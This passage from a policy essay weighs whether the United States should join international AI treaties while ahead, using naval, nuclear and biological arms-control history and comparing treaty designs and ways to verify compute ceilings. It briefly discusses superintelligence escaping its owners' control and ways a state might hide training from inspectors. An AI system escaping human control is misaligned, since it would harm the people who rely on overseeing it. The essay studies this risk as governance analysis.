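| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of the American total, which they considered the minimum for defeating an American fleet that crossed the Pacific. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Japan would settle for 60%. In exchange for Japan accepting 60%, the United States promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, which made it harder for the American navy to fight near Japan.

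Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw from the treaty. R Street dates Japan's unrestricted building from then, but the treaty required two years' notice, so its limits applied until the end of 1936. Japan had already cheated by building cruisers heavier than it declared. In November 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The United States and Britain, under a new treaty with France, kept to 35,000 tons until the middle of 1938, and the American navy designed its next six battleships around that figure. R Street is right that the others went on observing a limit Japan had dropped, but they did so for only about a year and a half.

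Historians disagree about who gained. Sadao Asada describes how Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, accepted 60% because he believed Japan could not afford a race with American industry. The Japanese navy already took nearly a third of the national budget. On this account the treaty protected Japan, because the United States could otherwise have built a much larger fleet. Robert Kaufman, a critic of the interwar naval treaties, blames them for encouraging American complacency.

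But the United States could have built more ships only if Congress had paid for them. In 1921 Congress was trying to cut naval spending, and until 1934 it did not authorise all the ships the treaties allowed. For most of that period, Congress limited the navy more than the treaty did. The treaty spared the United States a building race it had little wish to fund, and for about 15 years it kept Japan's battleship fleet smaller than its admirals wanted.

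The end of the limits did not clearly favour Japan, although R Street suggests it did. In 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the American fleet by about 70%. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet, at about 70% of American strength in late 1941, would fall to about 30% by 1944, and some took this as a reason to fight soon. By freeing itself to build, Japan had also freed the United States, which could build far more. A leader with greater industrial capacity has less to fear from a rival that leaves openly, with notice, than from one that cheats in secret. But the leader's advantage can also make the rival want to leave, as Japan did because it resented the 60% limit.

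### Whether inspection would expose secrets

McBride and Thierer argue that monitoring an AI agreement would probably require deep access to models, training data and private code, which no government is likely to give a rival. A leading AI state would have to choose between a treaty it could not check and one that gave away its secrets.

As evidence, McBride and Thierer note that companies refused to give the first government AI safety institutes early access to their models. Companies have since become more open to outside checks. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Trump announced that he and leading AI executives had signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews. But a company that admits American reviewers may still refuse Chinese ones, and a treaty with China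 would need a way around such refusals.

R Street doubts that inspectors would know what to measure, because it sees no equivalent of naval tonnage in AI. A model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) is a poor guide to its abilities. But tonnage was also an imperfect measure, as Japan's overweight cruisers showed, and Finke's proposed ceiling would apply to computing power rather than parameters.

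Dodge and Hochberg's article also argues that computing power, model weights, engineers and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings," partly because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (According to a footnote, Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of that part of the article.) The example shows that it would be difficult to ban harmful uses while permitting harmless ones. It is much weaker evidence against a ceiling on training, which would apply whatever the model was for.

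The alternative that Dodge and Hochberg prefer, denying China advanced chips, also requires a good deal of monitoring, because the United States and its allies must know where the chips go and who rents time on them. They acknowledge that current controls leak, citing a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents in which at least 11 organisations sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. If leaks like these make a treaty hopeless, they should also reduce confidence in export controls. Export controls do have one advantage for the United States, which is that American companies will not have slowed down in the meantime if the controls fail.

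A leader can also lose technology through agreements to share it. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to make nuclear materials and expertise available for peaceful use. Some of what countries received under such arrangements ended up in weapons programmes. They think the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members, could spread AI technology to China and its allies in the same way. This is a sensible reason for the United States to avoid an agreement to share advanced models, but not to avoid a limit that requires no sharing.

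### Who should write the rules

Kratsios also objects to global rules on democratic grounds. He holds that each people's own representatives should write its AI rules, because the rules should fit that people's needs. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told delegates that AI governance "must be local" and dismissed international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination." The United States still endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, presumably because it considered the text too symbolic to threaten self-determination.

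A binding agreement need not create a global regulator. American legislators would have a say in it, since the Senate must consent to a treaty and Congress would probably have to pass a law to apply it to companies. But Congress can't make rules for developers in China, whose models could endanger Americans too. In an ordinary treaty, a country gives up some freedom so that a rival will do the same, and Kratsios's choice between symbolism and sacrifice leaves out that bargain.

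McBride and Thierer worry that limits on what AI systems can do might also limit speech, and that other countries could press the United States to give up some First Amendment protection. But a treaty would be a poor way to weaken that protection. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court refused to let an agreement with Britain override Americans' right to a jury trial, and the same rule should apply to free speech.

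Opponents of joining have a stronger argument about shared values. People within a single country disagree about what a "safe" or "fair" model would be, so governments with very different political systems are even less likely to agree. But this counts mainly against treaties that set standards for how AI should treat people, since two governments could agree on a limit on computing power without agreeing about fairness.

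When Vance complained in Paris about "onerous international rules," his examples were two of the European Union's own laws, the Digital Services Act and GDPR, its data protection law. American companies must follow these laws when they do business in the EU, whether or not the United States joins any treaty. Staying out of treaties does not remove such rules, and Washington may need to negotiate if it wants Europe to relax them.

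The administration does see some use in working with other countries. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the United States was talking with its allies about joint responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). But such coordination would not restrain China.

### Whether existing law is enough

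The United States has little reason to accept new rules if existing ones already cover the harm. Trump made this argument about civilian AI after meeting the executives in September. He said that developers understood they had to police themselves, and that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI."

That is plausible for crimes such as fraud, where prosecutors can punish an offender and deter others. It is much less plausible for a disaster that no punishment could undo, or for a developer beyond the reach of American police. Companies can also prevent some harm by policing themselves. The day before the meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But a company that stops voluntarily cannot be sure that its competitors will stop too.

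The American argument on autonomous weapons is more detailed and predates Trump's return to office. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Biden administration thought it was too early to negotiate a binding treaty and feared that one would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology in the countries that complied.

The Trump administration submitted a working paper on autonomous weapons on November 4, 2026, before the review conference in Geneva, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. According to *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, a Bulgarian article based on Newsweek's reporting, the administration argues that the law of war already applies to these weapons. It says governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that such rules avoid creating a separate legal regime for the states that ratify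 a treaty. It also argues that nobody has shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively harmful, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.

The law of war requires a military to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that these duties cover autonomous weapons, but says in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) that militaries will struggle to obey them if they cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects. Someone who activates such a weapon may not know what it will hit, when or where. The Red Cross therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons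 regulation* (2026) reported.

The American claim about protecting civilians could well be true of some weapons. A system that reliably intercepts incoming missiles is very different from a drone that searches a city for people to attack. This difference supports a ban with carefully chosen exceptions, but it doesn't show that every new restriction is unnecessary.

The appeal to existing law is also hard to reconcile with the fear of cheating. Secretary of State Marco Rubio recently warned against "quoting laws to men with swords," according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, though he was not talking about autonomous weapons specifically. If enemies who ignore the law make a new treaty worthless, they should make the existing law of war worthless too. Yet the United States accepts the existing law without waiting for every enemy to obey it. That suggests it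 objects more specifically to giving up weapons it may later find useful.

Before talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, the United States made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries to win support for its position, according to Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). India, Turkey and Russia also preferred guidelines to a treaty. Even so, 163 states voted in October for a UN resolution calling for negotiations, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reported. Only Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea joined the United States in voting against it. By abstaining, China remained as free as the United States to build the weapons and avoided voting against most of the world.

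## The case for joining while ahead

Supporters and opponents of an agreement both start from the American lead, but supporters conclude that the United States should negotiate while others still need something from it. Some want to make the lead last. Others worry about what a frightened rival might do, or doubt that finishing first would be safe. These reasons don't all support the same agreement.

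### Rules that outlast a lead

Countries that win great wars face a similar choice on a larger scale. They can dominate the others, abandon them, or tie everyone, themselves included, into lasting institutions. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, finds that leading states relied more and more on institutions in the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, NATO and several alliances in Asia, although it was strong enough to refuse any limit on its power.

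Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, explains this as a trade. The leader gives up some freedom to use its power, and in return weaker states accept rules that suit the leader and will remain after it declines. They agree because the rules make the leader less likely to bully or desert them. A wide gap in power makes the trade easier, since the leader has more restraint to offer and weaker states have more to fear without it.

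The leader should join before its advantage fades. Ikenberry (2005) argued in *Power and liberal order* that the United States should strengthen international rules while it was still the only superpower, because protecting its interests would be harder once countries such as China had risen.

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They expect China to build very powerful systems whatever the United States does, because it has the engineers and lacks only computing power, which the United States cannot withhold forever. They therefore want a deal before China turns its full industrial strength to AI. Brundage and Werner believe China could build a giant data centre much faster than the United States could if its leaders thought their rule depended on it.

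It is less clear that the lead is shrinking now. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, puts it at only two or three months, down from more than a year. Tests of public models suggest six to eight months, and the gap may be growing. If it is, the United States will have a stronger bargaining position next year and has no reason to hurry into an agreement.

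A lead of several months is also a weaker position than the United States held in 1945, when it produced roughly half the world's industrial output and its allies needed its money and protection. China wants American chips, but it doesn't depend on the United States for its defence. It also isn't a democracy, and Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at binding themselves, partly because outsiders can see how they make decisions and try to influence them. He attributes the limited results of the 1815 settlement mainly to governments that could not make such commitments. His theory therefore supports writing AI rules with Europe and Japan more than it supports a treaty with China.

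Influencing friendly governments can take fairly little effort. In *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration*, written after the Paris summit, Knight (2025) urged American officials and companies to help draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to put more effort into technical standards bodies. Knight, a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, shared Vance's dislike of heavy European regulation but thought participation was the way to lighten it. The EU published the code in July 2025, and most of the leading American developers signed it, so its wording matters to them whether or not their government helped write it.

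### Equal rules and unequal influence

The United States has long controlled the IMF with only about 17% of the votes, according to Stone's *Controlling institutions* (2011), so a leading power may have less reason to worry that other members will outvote it.

Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, describes an unwritten exchange. In ordinary times, members follow the formal rules, which give weaker states more say than their power alone would. When a leading state cares intensely about a decision, the others let it take temporary control, because the organisation would be worth less to them if that state left.

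The IMF's structure makes such intervention easy because its executive board is weak and its management is strong, which lets Washington work through a back channel. Stone expects American influence to show mainly when an important country urgently needs money and the United States wants an exception to the lending rules. He tests this against the IMF's records of loan conditions and five financial crises, from Mexico in 1994 to Argentina in 2001. But too many exceptions damage the IMF's legitimacy, and Stone thinks it has leaned so far towards American preferences that it has lost much of that legitimacy in developing countries.

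A leading power that followed this model would want an AI organisation to give wide discretion to its director and little authority to any court, because judges have to justify their decisions in law. It could then hope to influence which risks the organisation studied or how quickly it relaxed a limit. But informal control suits lending much better than arms control. Other IMF members can accept a generous loan to Mexico, but an American training run above an agreed ceiling would probably end the agreement, because China could hardly accept it.

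### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned a technological lead into a legal status. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as the successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections to verify compliance. Each of the five can veto any amendment.

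In return, the five promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. They also agreed to cooperate on peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. That last promise constrained them little for years, as the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. It has since fallen to about 12,000.

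The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a good deal for the nuclear powers. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Of those nine, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. American protection also kept the number down by persuading countries such as West Germany and Japan that they could do without a bomb.

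But the treaty did not preserve the American lead over the Soviet Union. The two superpowers drafted it together to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the Soviet arsenal overtook the American one in number of warheads about ten years later. An AI treaty on this model would give China the same recognised status as the United States and restrict everyone else. China might well accept such a treaty, and it could keep dangerous systems out of many other hands, but it would not help keep the United States ahead of China.

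The members at first agreed to the treaty for only 25 years. When they met in 1995 to decide whether to extend it, the nuclear powers promised to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and the members made the treaty permanent.

### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. It seemed to favour the United States, which had carried out more than 1,000 tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China. American laboratories could use their test data to check ageing weapons by computer simulation. A country with less data would find it harder to design new weapons, such as warheads small enough for several to fit on one missile. President Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, in September 1996.

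Clinton's supporters in the 1999 Senate debate on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty included the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and four of his predecessors. They pointed out that the United States had stopped testing in 1992 and had no plans to resume, so the treaty would mostly restrict other countries. It would also allow on-site inspections. Clinton had said he was prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the laboratories could no longer vouch for an essential type of weapon without testing it.

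The opponents, who included six former secretaries of defence, thought the American advantage would decay. Warheads age, and the people who had designed and tested them would retire. Nobody had yet proved that simulations could replace test explosions over several decades. Opponents also feared that Russia or China would hide very small tests and keep learning while the United States obeyed the ban.

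On October 13, 1999, the treaty won 48 votes in the Senate, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed, and 51 senators voted against it. The arguments may not have decided every vote. Sixty-two senators had asked to postpone the decision, but the Republican leadership and the White House could not agree on terms.

The worries about ageing weapons have not come true so far. The United States has kept certifying its arsenal every year without explosive nuclear tests. From the Senate vote to the end of 2025, only North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons, six times. The treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The United States and China have not done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

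The worry about hidden tests is harder to dismiss. In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear explosion in 2020, which China denied. Inspectors could have helped settle the matter, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. American ratification alone would not have brought it into force, since India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Still, the Senate's vote made inspections less likely, and it preserved a freedom to test that the United States did not use. That freedom may yet matter, because in October 2025 Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

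The nuclear test ban would have stopped new experiments everywhere and let each country keep what it had already learned. A freeze on all new AI training, unlike a common ceiling, would likewise leave the United States with the best models. But the American advantage would probably shrink faster than it did with nuclear weapons, because a rival could steal a model or find better ways to use the models it already had.

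### The renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. The American programme was large and technically successful. Trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had suggested that an attack could infect people over a very wide area.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that biological weapons could give smaller countries a cheap means of mass killing. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from a successful program that showed others how to get something similar for less. Officials also doubted that soldiers would find much use for a weapon that acts slowly and depends on the weather. And Nixon wanted to answer public criticism of the chemicals that American forces were using in Vietnam.

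Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, then supported the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, but it may have done more to discourage the weaker states that worried Meselson, as few countries are known to have built biological weapons since then.

Some AI capabilities have the same economics. The first model that can help design a dangerous virus may be very expensive to train, but copying it costs almost nothing. A leading power could therefore gain from a ban on releasing such models even if its own were the best in the world. This is a good reason to limit particular abilities, but a much weaker reason to limit AI in general. Nixon could easily give up biological weapons because the United States still had nuclear weapons, but the country has no substitute for frontier AI.

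### Reassuring a frightened rival

A country that seems about to dominate the world may provoke its rivals into attacking first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could avoid this. Some people expect AI to give its first owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest think this may well be impossible, since other countries would still have nuclear weapons. But China might fear it anyway, and a war to prevent it would be terrible for the United States even if the United States won. They suggest that the United States promise never to use AI to threaten another country's survival.

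A promise not to dominate others is hard to believe. The gains from domination might be so great that no penalty agreed today could outweigh them. Even if the present government is sincere, a later one may not be, and overwhelming power might change the intentions of the people who hold it.

Patell and Guest show the difficulty with a simple model. An aggressive government will keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominating its rival. If the penalty is smaller, an aggressive government will make the same promise as a peaceful one and break it once it is strong enough. The rival therefore learns nothing from the promise. Spending money in advance to look sincere doesn't help either, because an aggressive government would also spend it to avoid being attacked before it is strong enough.

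Some of the remedies Patell and Guest consider are modest. Congress could strengthen its control over decisions to strike first, and developers could instruct their models to respect other countries' sovereignty. A more drastic remedy would be for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would agree to anything like that today.

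They are more hopeful if the rival is uncertain. China may doubt that AI could bring such dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that Americans would abuse it. In that case, even an imperfect promise might be enough to prevent a war. The promise also might not have to last long if China expects to catch up.

Patell and Guest discuss promises the United States could make alone, and leave joint agreements to future research. A treaty limiting AI training would instead prevent the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. China would then have to rely more on the inspections than on American intentions.

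How much this matters depends on how likely a preventive war is, and experts disagree widely about that. The years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, are somewhat reassuring because the Soviet Union built its own instead of attacking. In 2025, Brundage and Werner did not think Beijing yet saw AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival. But they warned that if it did, it might neglect safety to catch up, or might move sooner against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

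A treaty that reassures China may be a poor way to lock in an American lead, because China would have little reason to feel safer under an agreement meant to keep it behind.

### When winning is also dangerous

Some Americans argue that the United States must build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) before China does, because whoever has it first will gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that premise for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from it.

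If superintelligence could defeat any army, China and Russia would have good reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished building it. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war. A system that powerful could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. AI would probably have to improve very suddenly to give one country a decisive advantage, and that would leave little time to make it safe. The few people in charge of the system would have as much power over other Americans as over foreigners, so the race could end the democracy it was meant to defend.

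Some researchers conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, although many people treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint is then stable once each side believes the other will hold back.

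Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with invented payoffs. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. Even imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

But the conclusion depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the same game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The Associated Press reported that Trump has often said the country that leads in AI "wins", which suggests that he would assign a high value to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman can reply that anyone who expects so much from superintelligence should also fear it, but a government may believe in the benefits without believing in the danger.

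Even a government that believed in both might race if it distrusted its rival enough. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government concerned only with national survival would build it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the September summit that Trump and Xi needed only to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries. That acknowledgment matters a good deal in a trust dilemma, because each side has to know that the other is afraid too.

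Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to superintelligence. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because military and civilian systems are nearly impossible to tell apart and both will be everywhere. A leading power that agreed with them would join a treaty limited to the largest and most advanced projects, but might reasonably refuse a broader one.

### Whether later leaders would keep the bargain

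American governments have often abandoned agreements that earlier ones made. In 1985 the Reagan administration reinterpreted the 1972 treaty on missile defences to allow tests of new space-based systems, and George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002. President Obama agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015, and Trump left that deal in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying.

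The United States has even disabled rules it did much to create. Together with the EU, it pushed through the World Trade Organization in 1995, with a court-like system for settling disputes. The United States later blocked the appointment of appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear new cases. This fits Stone's view that a country with attractive alternatives cannot credibly promise to obey rules that badly hurt its interests. Ikenberry also noted that a very powerful state is tempted to bargain with other countries one at a time, because it can often get more that way than by following common rules.

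Being able to leave makes joining less risky for the United States, but it also makes an American promise less valuable to China, which will offer less in return. The American restraints that lasted were mostly ones that later presidents had little wish to break. The United States has kept its renunciation of biological weapons for more than 50 years, and under a treaty it never ratified, it went decades without testing a nuclear weapon. Later presidents would be much more tempted to break a limit on frontier AI.

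### Whether a rival would accept second place

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement to slow AI that would leave it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get a deal acceptable to both sides. The Associated Press reports that Beijing already accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly on AI. There are precedents for such a refusal. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, partly because it would have left the United States as the only country with the bomb for some time. China called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory and did not join until 1992, even though the treaty recognised it as a nuclear power.

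Ikenberry points out that a weaker state may prefer to wait if it expects the leader's power to decline. This complicates the case for the United States joining quickly. If both governments believe that China is catching up, the United States has a reason to sign now, but China has a reason to wait for better terms. China would sign early only if it feared harm from American power or from AI itself in the meantime, or if the United States offered it something valuable.

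Leading powers have usually had to make concessions to secure such agreements, as the United States did with Japan in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and the nuclear powers did in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. China would probably ask for advanced chips, which the United States has been making harder for it to get.

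## The case for joining only on conditions

A leading power can also set conditions for signing. The usual ones are that its main rival accepts the same limits, that each side can check the other's compliance, and that either can leave if the agreement goes wrong. Some opponents of AI treaties, such as R Street, are already close to this position.

China would get the same terms. It could use any exit that the United States obtained, and the United States could inspect Chinese data centres only if it let China inspect American ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that governments' ability to reach an agreement may depend on how well they can tell who is complying.

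### Three designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would have to include the United States and China. It is called conditional because a developer could keep training a very large model only while public testing institutes believed the risk was acceptable. Otherwise, its government would have to make it pause. The institutes would also decide what counts as "very large". Earlier proposals set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations (the basic calculations a chip performs).

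This design has two drawbacks for a leading AI state. Like a common ceiling, it would probably stop American companies first. The institutes would also have to accept one another's results, because governments may let only their own testers look deep inside a model. The United States would then depend on Chinese testers to judge Chinese models.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for a model it released in 2024. Smaller runs above 10²² would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The two countries would govern the agreement together, each with a veto. Members would also restrict research into better training methods, possibly for decades. Scher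 and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would cede the American lead, but they accept this because they think superintelligence could kill everyone.

Finke's proposed ceiling would not restrict research, and it would have an end date. A new organisation would have five years to work out when members could safely raise the ceiling. If members could not agree on the organisation's proposals by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse.

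| | Conditional treaty | US–China draft | Time-limited ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | United States and China | United States and China, then as many others as possible | NATO members and China (assumed) |
| What it limits | Large models that fail an audit | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Computing power per training run |
| Who inspects | Public institutes and accredited auditors, perhaps also an international body | A joint technical body, plus American and Chinese inspectors | Left open |
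| How a party leaves | No exit clause | 12 months' notice, after giving up or disabling its AI chips | 4 months' notice |

The US–China draft barely allows a leading state to leave. During the year of notice, the United States would have to hand over or disable every large group of AI chips on its territory, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, other members could still use force against it if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be this hard because one departure could restart the race. But these terms would not satisfy a government that insists on being able to leave.

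Finke's ceiling is much easier to leave, and its end date also favours the leader. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing. American companies have far more computing power to prepare with, so China might see the fifth anniversary as the start of a race it would lose.

### What the leader could offer

Scholefield and colleagues review incentives for joining and find trade and benefit-sharing the most promising. One plan would set up an international body to certify countries that follow common safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Benefit-sharing could also help the United States, the leader, if it brought American companies more customers abroad.

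Under the US–China draft, only members could own large groups of AI chips, and chip sales between members would normally be allowed. But sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. The difference matters to a leading state because a chip is out of date in a few years, while a factory can make new ones for much longer.

Selling chips to China would also do less harm under a ceiling than it does now, because Chinese companies could use them to serve more customers but not to train a model above the limit. China could still take the chips and then leave the agreement, so the draft requires a departing country to give them up. The same clause makes it so hard for the United States to leave. Finke's four-month exit has no such protection.

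### Who goes first

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up on conditions. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented the plan to a United Nations commission that June. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. It would inspect all other nuclear activity, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

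Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. Controls would come later, and the veto would stay.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Moscow feared that the inspectors would spy, and their findings would have shown the United States, among other things, where to aim. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some, although the Americans would still have known how to make more.

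The commission approved the American plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union later made some concessions, accepting periodic inspections in 1947 and proposing in 1948 that the ban and the controls begin together. The United States thought the inspections too weak. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

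The United States gave up very little by making the offer, since it went on building and testing bombs during the talks. It also gained very little. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and he probably would not have stopped it on any terms that included foreign inspectors.

A limit on AI would raise the same dispute. China could demand that American companies stop first because they are ahead, and the United States could demand that inspectors start work before anyone stops. Scher and colleagues sketch a way around this in which both countries move together. They would first tell each other where their large data centres are and announce big training runs in advance. They would then try out inspection methods before the limits began. This approach is more promising than either plan of 1946, but it still requires each government to tell a rival where its most valuable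 computers are.

### What inspectors could check

Verification works best when it reveals only the answer to one question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, but their warheads were arranged differently, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, without dismantling anything.

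No single measurement does this for AI. *Summary* (2026), a short guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists what governments would want to know: where the AI chips are, what they are doing, and what the resulting models can do. Each is harder to find out than the one before and requires disclosing more.

**Chip production** is the easiest place to start. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate memory production. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore count most new AI chips and trace them to their buyers. They would learn who is buying how many chips, which is commercially sensitive but reveals little about how anyone trains a model. Manufacturers already keep sales records, and export controls already restrict some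 buyers, but no international body monitors the factories.

Counting new chips would miss those already sold or smuggled, which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes as much harder to track. China also has a growing chip industry, and its factories would have to admit inspectors.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much space and electricity, and satellites and power records can already reveal them. Scher and colleagues think a site equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be hard to conceal, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one equivalent to 10,000. The researchers are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 the search could become very difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a country could hide a data centre on the seabed, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one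 there large enough to train a frontier model.

The US–China draft proposes a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform that many. At the same rate, 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days, and intelligence agencies might never find a site of that size. If the limit were a thousand times higher, the same site would need more than 30 years to reach it. A leader that cares about catching cheats should therefore prefer a high limit, which would also restrict its own work less.

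**Inspections on the ground** could begin now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. The most demanding kind of audit, which adds constant monitoring and takes sample chips apart, is not yet feasible. An inspector who only counts chips and reads power meters learns little about a company's methods. Under the missile treaty, Soviet and American inspectors stood outside each other's factory gates and could weigh or X-ray large vehicles as they left. Similar inspections at a data centre would show how much electricity it used and how much data went in and out, but not what the chips were doing.

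The US–China draft has an obvious gap at military sites. It allows less physical access to them, and as written it lets either country block a surprise inspection, even of its own sites. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote. A leading state that wants to detect cheating would need a rule closer to the convention's.

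### Looking at the training itself

To enforce a ceiling, inspectors also have to know whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running does, so inspectors could require slow cables in data centres that are only allowed to run models. They could also measure power use and network traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists both as possible methods, along with repeating part of a company's declared work to see whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what passes between a data centre and the outside world as evidence for later checks, using equipment that does not require the two sides to trust the same processor. Most of these methods are still proposals or prototypes.

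The most thorough inspections could threaten the American lead by showing Chinese inspectors the methods behind it. Before any training run above 10²², the US–China draft would require a company to show officials all its training code and data. Inspectors could not take any files away, but they could remember the methods they saw. If everyone has to stay under the same ceiling, better methods are most of the leader's remaining advantage.

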